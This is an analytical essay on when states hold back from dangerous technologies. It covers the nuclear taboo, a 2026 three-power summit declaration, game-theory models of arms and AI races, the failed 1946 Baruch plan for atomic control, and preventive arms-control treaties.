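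The taboo may be stronger among officials, who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2018 Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 Cold War wargames in which American officials and experts played out crises. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against enemies that had none. They were unsure how the other side would respond, and many seemed to be simply following earlier restraint. Such a habit is weaker than a conviction, because a single use might end it.

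### The declaration of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' presidents. Xinhua published the full text of their short four-point declaration as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and told the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

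The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) traces the sentence about nuclear war to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who first endorsed it in 1985. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Britain and France, repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022) also called avoiding war between nuclear states one of their "foremost responsibilities" and said that nuclear weapons should serve only to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. The new Shenzhen declaration contains neither statement.

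Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves out the war in Ukraine and the American conflict with Iran, and sets no date for the dialogue. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. The declaration puts no limits on any arsenal, although New START had expired in February. More important for the norm against conquest, this declaration "toward peace" by three permanent members of the Security Council does not mention aggression, borders or the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

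Repeating the sentence from 1985 still has some value. Woolf had suggested in July that nuclear states could begin to repair their norms by reissuing such statements, and it would have been alarming if the three had met and declined to do so. But the events of 2022 show that such statements do little to restrain a government that intends to fight a conventional war.

China's position on arms control may have moved a little. It has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. Beijing has long said it would not discuss arms control with them until they had made deep cuts. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen called for the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons, as Chinese leaders usually do, but did not repeat that condition.

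## When is it in states' interest to hold back together?

The presidents who met in Shenzhen promised a dialogue but accepted no limits. A government considering limits on a dangerous technology has to guess what its rivals will do, because holding back alone could leave it weaker without making it safer. Game theorists usually model this choice as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In the stag hunt, which comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who expects his partner to chase a hare does better to chase one too.

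Suppose that two states, A and B, can each restrain or race, and that higher numbers are better:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 2 each |

If A thinks B will show restraint with probability q, restraint is worth 4q to A, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is therefore better for A only if q is above 2/3. This is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable because neither state gains by changing course alone.

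The bar is high because a state does so badly when it is cheated. If A could detect B's programme early enough to catch up, A's payoff from being cheated might rise from 0 to 1.5, and the bar would fall to 1/3. Later sections cover detection.

If the payoff from racing alone were 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner could dictate terms to the loser, racing would be worth 2 + 3q. That is more than the 4q from holding back for any possible q. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and A should race even if it is certain that B will not. Raising the payoff from being cheated to 1.5 would no longer be enough. Detection would also have to cut the cheater's payoff from 5 to below 4, for example by letting the other side respond before the cheater had gained anything.

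States can have reason to hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma if they face it repeatedly. If each state responds to cheating by racing from then on, a cheater gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. Restraint is then the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above 1/3. Arms control has often worked under such conditions, because a state that built a few extra missiles would still face the same rival the next year. If a technology let its first owner win permanently, there would be no later round in which to punish cheating.

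### What danger changes

These numbers leave out the risk of a shared disaster. Suppose a state that races alone gets 5, minus an expected loss of x that both states suffer if either races. If B races, A suffers that loss whatever it does, so racing is still better for A by 2. If B restrains, A can avoid the loss by restraining too, which gives it 4 instead of 5 − x. Once x is above 1, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, and A should restrain if q, the probability that B restrains, is above 2/(1 + x). That threshold is 2/3 when x is 2 and 1/3 when x is 5.

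So danger matters, but beyond a certain point trust matters more. If two states put x at 5 but each sees only a 20 per cent chance that the other will hold back, both should race. If they put x at 2 and each sees an 80 per cent chance, both should hold back, even though the technology is much less dangerous.

This assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If it did, A could make itself safer by stopping even if B kept racing. If the extra danger lowered A's payoff by more than 2, restraint would be A's best choice whatever B did.

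### Experiments with shared disasters

People don't always do what such calculations recommend. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put German students into 30 groups of six. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If the total fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the group.

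Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, as did one of the ten facing 50 per cent and none of those facing 10 per cent. A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep an average of €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. So at 50 per cent and below, the students had little selfish reason to help their group reach the target. At 90 per cent they had a very good reason, but half the groups still narrowly failed.

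Milinski's students could see each other's payments but not discuss them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players make non-binding proposals and pledges before paying. They split 400 students in Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15 of the €20 they had been given to cover such a loss. Some groups knew exactly how many chips they needed. Others knew only that a spinning wheel would pick the number, between 100 and 200, after they had paid.

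| Chips needed | Loss in a disaster | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold did a great deal. When the students knew the threshold, 98 per cent of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they did not, about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. Only four of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. That chance was at most 20 per cent, and all four groups lost when the wheel was spun.

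With a known threshold of 150, a student who held back a few chips could trigger the catastrophe for the whole group and personally lose €15, so cheating was foolish as long as the others paid. Barrett had described this mechanism in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, where "nature herself enforces an agreement". With an uncertain threshold, each chip above 100 cut the risk by only one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the ordinary benefit, but an expensive chip cost €1. Since the same chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole, the students were back in a prisoner's dilemma.

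Somewhat better knowledge of the threshold may not be enough to restore cooperation. By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip would be worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds shrank from 100 chips to less than about 16. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested for such a dividing line and found that groups succeeded when the uncertainty was small and failed when it was large. Still, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people contribute more when they know that a dangerous threshold exists, even if its location is uncertain, than when they see only gradual harm.

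These experiments can show how people respond when a researcher changes only one feature of a problem, but not how often governments would succeed. Students risk small sums, play once and answer to no voters or generals, while governments have years to negotiate and can write penalties into a treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If losing that trade costs a country more than it gains by staying out, it will want to join as long as enough others do.

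The problem is also harder for governments because a state that cheats on a weapons agreement may be able to threaten the states that kept it, whereas a student who bought no chips only saved a few euros. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar experiment in which communication helped cooperative players to persevere but didn't change the behavior of committed free riders. A free rider does more harm between two rival states, whose cooperation fails if either one cheats, than in a group of ten, which may survive it.

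### How competition eats into safety

States in a race also choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so care slows a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

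A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows even its own capability, all choose the same safety level. A team that trims its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety, while a larger μ means more, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. The other cases have longer formulas. With μ = 2 they give these chances of disaster:

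| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing where they stand in a race can make teams take more risks. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas teams that know nothing about their own position have neither reason. However, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

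The teams in this model choose once and cannot make an agreement, so they have no use for information about whether a rival is keeping one. The model therefore does not show that states should hide their AI programmes from each other, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust. The rows with e = 1 may also overstate the risk between states, because a government that expected its citizens to survive a defeat but not a disaster would be unlikely to rate the two as equally bad.

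### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Several recent papers treat the race for advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Because safety work slows a state down, any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. But this measure of security has no term for a disaster, so a state in the model can never decide that the race is too dangerous to run.

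Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They start from two assumptions that make racing tempting to the United States: that ASI would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If both are true, a race might provoke a war between great powers, and either side might lose control of the ASI it built. A state that cared most about survival would therefore prefer mutual restraint, if it could get it.

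*Against racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The worked example leaves this out because it treats q as fixed. If A's decision to race would lead a hesitant B to race too, A has less to gain from racing than the table shows.

As danger grows, the same race can pass from one game to another. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a state 1 for winning safely and −C for losing control of an ASI. They assume that a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control and that one that paused has none. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI, their formulas give the following results:

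- If C is below about 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both a race and a mutual pause are stable, as in a stag hunt.
- If C is above 8.9, each state should pause whatever the other does.

If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. They think governments are growing more worried and that a moratorium may be closer than most people assume. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and official statements, which show concern but are little guide to how a government would weigh it against losing to a rival.

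Two RAND studies also find that cooperation is possible. According to Tan's summary, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also considers risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

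Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In his model the race is already under way and the loser gets almost nothing. Both sides would suffer equally from a disaster, so its cost cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, just as x dropped out of A's choice when B was racing. Greater danger therefore doesn't slow the race, and states deploy systems in more cases where the expected result is worse than having no system at all. Tan expects even a serious accident to change little, and favors holding developers liable or making the winner share the prize. Sharing seems the more promising remedy between states, since under anarchy nobody can make a superpower pay damages.

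Much of this disagreement depends on whether a state can reduce the danger by its own choice. It can't in Tan's model, but a leader can in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In that model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady speed, and the danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. A leader that slows down makes both firms safer, at least until its rival catches up.

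Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when danger is low, and that both racing and restraint are stable when it is moderate. When danger is high, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Restraint then becomes stable at a hazard rate of 0.5, and all-out racing stops being stable at 1. If safety research moved at nine tenths of top speed, these thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, in addition to making the technology safer.

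Secrecy works against restraint in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a new system, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, and at moderate levels of danger restraint holds only if the rival can react soon enough. The effect of transparency is less straightforward in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where stopping is permanent and each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. Both firms race until disaster strikes if trust is low, and almost certainly stop if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either can happen.

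Faster detection makes stopping first less risky, because a reasonable rival will soon notice and follow. But it also means a firm loses less by continuing until its rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. In one example, each firm believes there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is reasonable. Stopping together is possible if a firm takes more than about 2.3 years to learn that its rival has stopped, impossible if it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 years, and possible again below that. So little trust is enough only because the assumed danger is extreme, with about a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing.

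The heads of two AI companies have described their position in terms that resemble a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are not binding, and a company that meant to keep racing might say the same.

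### When leaders disagree about the danger

Most of these models give both sides the same estimate of the danger. Roussel and colleagues say they have not yet modelled differing beliefs. Real leaders may disagree widely about the danger, as AI researchers do. The LessWrong essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom, and two leaders who entered different estimates could conclude that they were playing different games.

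In the earlier example, where racing alone is worth 5 − x, suppose that A puts x at 5 and B puts it at 0.5. B values racing alone at 4.5 and mutual restraint at 4, so it will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it should race too, since it expects −3 from a mutual race and −5 from holding back alone. Both states then race, just as they would if A feared the technology as little as B does.

Two governments that both fear the danger may still race if each doubts that the other fears it. Suppose both put x at 2, so each should hold back only if it is more than 2/3 sure that the other will too. If each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other considers the danger trivial and will race, it can be at most 60 per cent sure that the other will hold back, so both will race. Declaring their fear in public may not help, because a government that was not afraid would also gain by persuading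 its rival to stop.

The threshold experiments were easier in this respect, because every student watched the same wheel and knew the odds. Their cooperation still collapsed when they did not know where the danger began. Nobody knows what level of AI capability would be dangerous, if any, so an agreement that relies on fear alone would face this problem too.

States could still agree on restraint without agreeing about the danger if racing alone brought smaller gains. If B thinks there is no danger, but inspections and penalties would cut its gain from racing alone to 3.5, mutual restraint, worth 4, is better for B too. B would still have to be more than 80 per cent sure that A would keep its side of the agreement before it held back.

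## Why did the plan to put atomic energy under international control fail in 1946?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to dispose of them eventually if every other country accepted international control of atomic energy. This is still the fullest attempt to govern a catastrophic technology while only one state had it. The effort began in November 1945, when President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic bombs and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of the UN Atomic Energy Commission* (1946) created it on 24 January, with a seat for every member of the Security Council and a permanent seat for Canada.

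### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The committee that prepared the American position, chaired by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known member. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

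The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owner intended. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the workers as well as the accounts. Few good scientists would want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognise a new kind of factory. Governments that suspected each other of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

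Barnard and colleagues therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, to own and run everything that could lead to a bomb. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, operate the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Any state that opened a uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the ore was for. The group called this a "red light", and reasoned that it is much easier to spot an operation that should not exist than to tell whether someone is misusing a lawful one.

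States and companies could still do safer work, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine. In time they could run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which nobody could use in a bomb without first treating it in a complex plant. The consultants thought a state that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. They were too optimistic, because denaturing does not work as experts then believed (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Mixing in ordinary uranium makes uranium-235 unusable in bombs until someone enriches it again, but plutonium has no equally good diluent.

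The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state could get far ahead by seizing those on its own soil. The design also depended on the fact that nobody could make atomic energy on a useful scale without uranium. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron could be used instead.

The report proposed that the United States hand over information and then facilities in stages, but did not say when the country would have to stop making bombs.

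### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson's committee and rewrote parts of the plan. According to Williams (2005), Baruch opened his speech to the commission on 14 June by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead."

Baruch's main additions were swift and certain sanctions for violators and a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. He also left more of the mining to private companies and wanted to begin with a survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order of steps.

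| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority starts to take over raw materials | A survey of raw materials | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The US gives them up at some later stage | The US gives them up once controls work | The US destroys them within three months |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
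| Punishment | Largely left open | Sanctions without a veto | National laws, and a Security Council with the veto |

The delegates spent much of the summer arguing about the Security Council veto, which mattered less than it seemed. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, observed that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary despite a veto, including going to war. But Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he could hardly drop it.

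On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted the majority's report with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). The report included the ban on vetoes (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Craig places this vote in the Security Council, as do Zaidi and Dafoe, but the Council had not yet received the report, since the agenda in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) dates the covering letter to 31 December. The Soviet Union could block a majority in the Council but not in the commission.

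The UN Security Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by then, although delegates kept talking. In May 1948 the commission reported a stalemate. The Council's *Resolution of 22 June 1948* (1948) passed by nine votes to none, with two Soviet-bloc abstentions, but it only forwarded the commission's three reports to the General Assembly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

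### Who disarms first?

Each proposal would have left the other side exposed if the process broke down halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and atomic facilities while the United States went on making bombs. If the United States then withdrew, it would know which sites to attack. Wallace told Truman that the Soviets had only "two cards", American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Soviet leaders had some reason to fear an attack, since several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before the Soviet Union could build a bomb.

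Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months and then hope that Moscow would accept serious controls. The Americans would still have had the engineers to build more, but they were bringing their troops home from Europe and relied on the bomb to balance the much larger Soviet army.

The Americans were also in no hurry to disarm. The Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) record Admiral Turner pointing out to Baruch's team and other senior officers on 22 August that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the plan's stages would take at least five years even if they overlapped. By his estimate, if they had begun in January 1947, the United States could have kept its bombs until 1952. Stalin refused the plan and had a bomb by August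 1949, more than two years before the Americans would have had to give up theirs under it.

A fairer sequence would have ensured that neither side was much worse off if the other quit at any point. That is difficult when the two sides have different things to give up. A state can rebuild a bomb, but it can't make a factory's location secret again after disclosing it. The consultants also wanted the United States to be in "a relatively secure position, compared to any other nation" if the plan failed. The Soviet Union could reasonably have wanted the same for itself, but no sequence could have left each country more secure than the other.

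### Secrecy, spies and reluctance

Even with a fairer sequence, the two sides would have disagreed about inspection. Groves told the August meeting that any of the processes used at Oak Ridge, the wartime enrichment site, would not be hard to hide inside a large American factory. Inspectors would therefore have needed to visit Soviet heavy industry in general, and Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the Americans enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet state's existence. International ownership would have made inspection easier, since a mine is harder to hide than a process inside a factory, but geologists would still have needed access to Soviet territory.

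Espionage probably mattered less. In February 1946 the American public learned that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic secrets. Craig thinks this helped turn Truman against the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, while Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians disagree about how the scandal affected American policy. It may have made a tougher negotiator more attractive, but the United States still made an offer. The State Department published the plan a month after the scandal broke, and Baruch based his own plan on it.

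Many American officials also saw little reason to hurry. In January 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, estimated that another great power would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb without outside help. Groves later likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior government science advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which is how long the Soviet Union took after Hiroshima. Admiral Leahy, the president's military chief of staff, advised Baruch to accept no limit on American production until the wartime allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and inspection had proved effective.

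Historians think that Stalin fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the project. Soviet officials also expected the Americans to dominate any international authority, whatever its charter said. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

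### Did both sides demand certainty?

Craig argues more broadly that neither side would give up its atomic programme without an ironclad guarantee that the other had done so too, which supports his case for a world state. He quotes the Joint Chiefs as saying that a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not good enough.

The chiefs actually wrote that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee", and they called a world state the final solution, but "as yet apparently unattainable". But in the same memorandum they recommended every effort to establish inspection and control, because the alternative was an arms race. They wanted the United States to lead, but not to destroy its bombs. They were therefore willing to support imperfect controls, but not to disarm in return for them. The memorandum is good evidence for Craig's claim about the American military, but it can't show what Stalin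 would have accepted.

Other Americans were more willing to take risks. The consultants wrote that any system of safeguards involves some risk, and that the question was whether that risk was worse than the risk of living with national atomic arsenals. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's advisers, said at the August meeting that risks were unavoidable and had to be balanced.

Inspectors can also catch 99 per cent of secret programmes with a much lower chance of detection in any one year, because building a bomb takes several years. If they had a 70 per cent chance of finding a programme each year, a four-year programme would have a 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent, chance of escaping. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because a good hiding place would probably stay good from one year to the next.

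### Could other terms have worked?

In *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, Chace (1996) blames the increasingly confrontational atmosphere for Acheson's failure to secure international control of atomic energy, and argues that the Cold War might never have happened if he had succeeded. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) criticizes American diplomacy for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed from an agreement.

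Washington had more generous ideas to draw on. According to a Department of Energy history of the months after the war, Bush and even Groves suggested that the president could announce a halt to bomb production once negotiations reached a suitable point. The United States would then store its bomb material in bars for later use in power plants, as partial proof of its good will. A State Department plan of December 1945 would have let a new stage begin before the previous one was complete. If Baruch had offered a halt and dropped his demand about the veto, he would have answered two of Moscow's main complaints.

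Halting American bomb production would probably not have satisfied Stalin, who wanted his own bomb and no inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think only very different circumstances could have changed the result, such as more accommodating Soviet leaders or two superpowers of equal military strength. The evidence favours their view over Chace's, but nobody tested how Stalin would respond to a halt. The United States would have risked little by trying one, since it could have resumed production if he refused.

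### What was peculiar to 1946

Some of the obstacles were specific to the period. Stalin could decide Soviet policy almost alone, the wartime allies were falling out over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the United States had the bomb while the Soviet Union had the larger army. Many Americans also believed there was a single "atomic secret" that they could keep by staying silent, although scientists kept telling them that the basic physics was already public.

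Other circumstances of 1946 made control easier than it might be for another technology. After the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, everyone knew the danger. Governments rather than private companies ran the atomic programmes, which depended on a scarce ore, uranium, that inspectors could watch. An engineered pathogen needs no material as distinctive, so the consultants' red light would be much harder to build in biology. Anyone proposing joint control of AI also needs to find something that inspectors can watch.

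Under any similar plan, the leading state would still have to give up its advantage and its rivals their secrecy, in an order that both sides could survive if the agreement collapsed. Inspections that reassured one side might also show it what to attack. The states would also have to agree on who ran the international authority, as they would with a world state.

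## Can a norm form before a dangerous technology is built or used?

A preventive norm is a norm or ban that states adopt before anyone has built, deployed or widely used a technology. It avoids a problem that arose in 1946, when international control of atomic weapons would have required the United States to give up a weapon it already owned. Nobody has an arsenal to destroy, so nobody has to disarm first, and no army depends on the weapon yet.

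States may also find it easier to agree while they don't know who would win a race. Suppose that a new weapon would bring a gain of 2 to the first state to get it and a loss of 3 to its rival. A state with an even chance of coming first would lose 0.5 on average by racing, so it should prefer a ban if it trusts its rival to keep it. If it thinks its chance is above 60 per cent, it should prefer to race.

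But at this early stage governments also don't know what the weapon is good for. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, review attempts at arms control since ancient times and point out that states may hesitate to give up something whose value they can't judge. At the Hague Peace Conference in 1899, Russia proposed a ban on submarines. Many delegates thought submarines would only ever defend coasts, and so would help countries too poor for a large navy. The conference voted the ban down. By 1915 German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning.

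| | How mature was it? | Expected military value | Who pushed for restraint? | Did major powers join? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Balloons existed but were hard to steer | Low, but likely to rise | Russia | Most did in 1899, few in 1907 | No |
| Weapons in Antarctica, 1959 | No weapons based there | Low | The US, after joint research | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons in space, 1967 | Within reach of both superpowers | Lower than missiles | The UN and both superpowers | Yes | So far |
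| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Not deployed | Lower than submarines | Malta, then both superpowers | Yes, except France | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Close to deployment | Moderate | Sweden, the Red Cross, campaigners | Yes | Largely |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2014 | In limited use | High | Campaigners and about 130 states | No | No ban yet |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | First experiments | Not discussed | The researchers | Not a treaty | Yes, until rules replaced it |
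| Mirror life, since 2024 | Perhaps 10 to 30 years away | Unclear | The researchers | No treaty yet | So far |

### Antarctica, space and the seabed

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica by the 1950s, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. But in 1957 and 1958 twelve countries ran research stations in Antarctica as part of a worldwide scientific programme, and the United States then invited the other eleven to negotiate. The treaty they signed in December 1959 bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, though armed forces may still carry supplies for scientists. It also sets the territorial claims aside and lets the parties inspect each other's stations at any time.

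The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and all weapons from the Moon. It does not cover missiles that only pass through space, or conventional weapons in orbit. The superpowers gave up little, because a bomb in orbit is over its target only at certain times and is hard to maintain, while a missile on the ground can reach another continent in about half an hour. They also had some experience of the danger, because an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific had disabled several satellites in 1962.

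The Soviet Union later came close to violating the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. From 1969 it deployed a missile designed to send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full orbit, and it tested the missile without a nuclear warhead. The United States accepted that this did not break the treaty. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon that would be placed in orbit to destroy satellites. Russia denied this, but vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that restated the ban.

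The seabed talks were more contentious. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the Soviet Union wanted to keep all military equipment off the ocean floor, including the sensors the United States used to track submarines. It also wanted every installation open to inspection. The United States replied that a nuclear base on the seabed would be too big to hide, and it refused to let inspectors near its other equipment. The 1971 treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction, beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, and mostly relies on states to monitor each other. Both sides already had missile submarines, which are much harder to find than fixed launchers.

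It is hard to tell from these three treaties which condition matters most, because all four were present in each case. The weapons offered little, their owners had better alternatives, the boundary was easy to recognise, and very few states could have crossed it.

### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers is a harder test, because two major powers were close to having the weapons. The lens of the eye makes a laser beam about 100,000 times more intense at the retina, so a laser too weak to burn skin can blind someone from far away. The damage happens before the person can blink, and surgeons can't repair it.

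By the early 1990s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. During the Falklands War of 1982, British warships had carried lasers for dazzling pilots but had not used them. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser. Its official purpose was to disable enemy gunsights and other optics, but it could also blind a soldier looking through them. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was offering a portable laser, the ZM-87, for sale at arms fairs and advertising that it could injure people's eyes.

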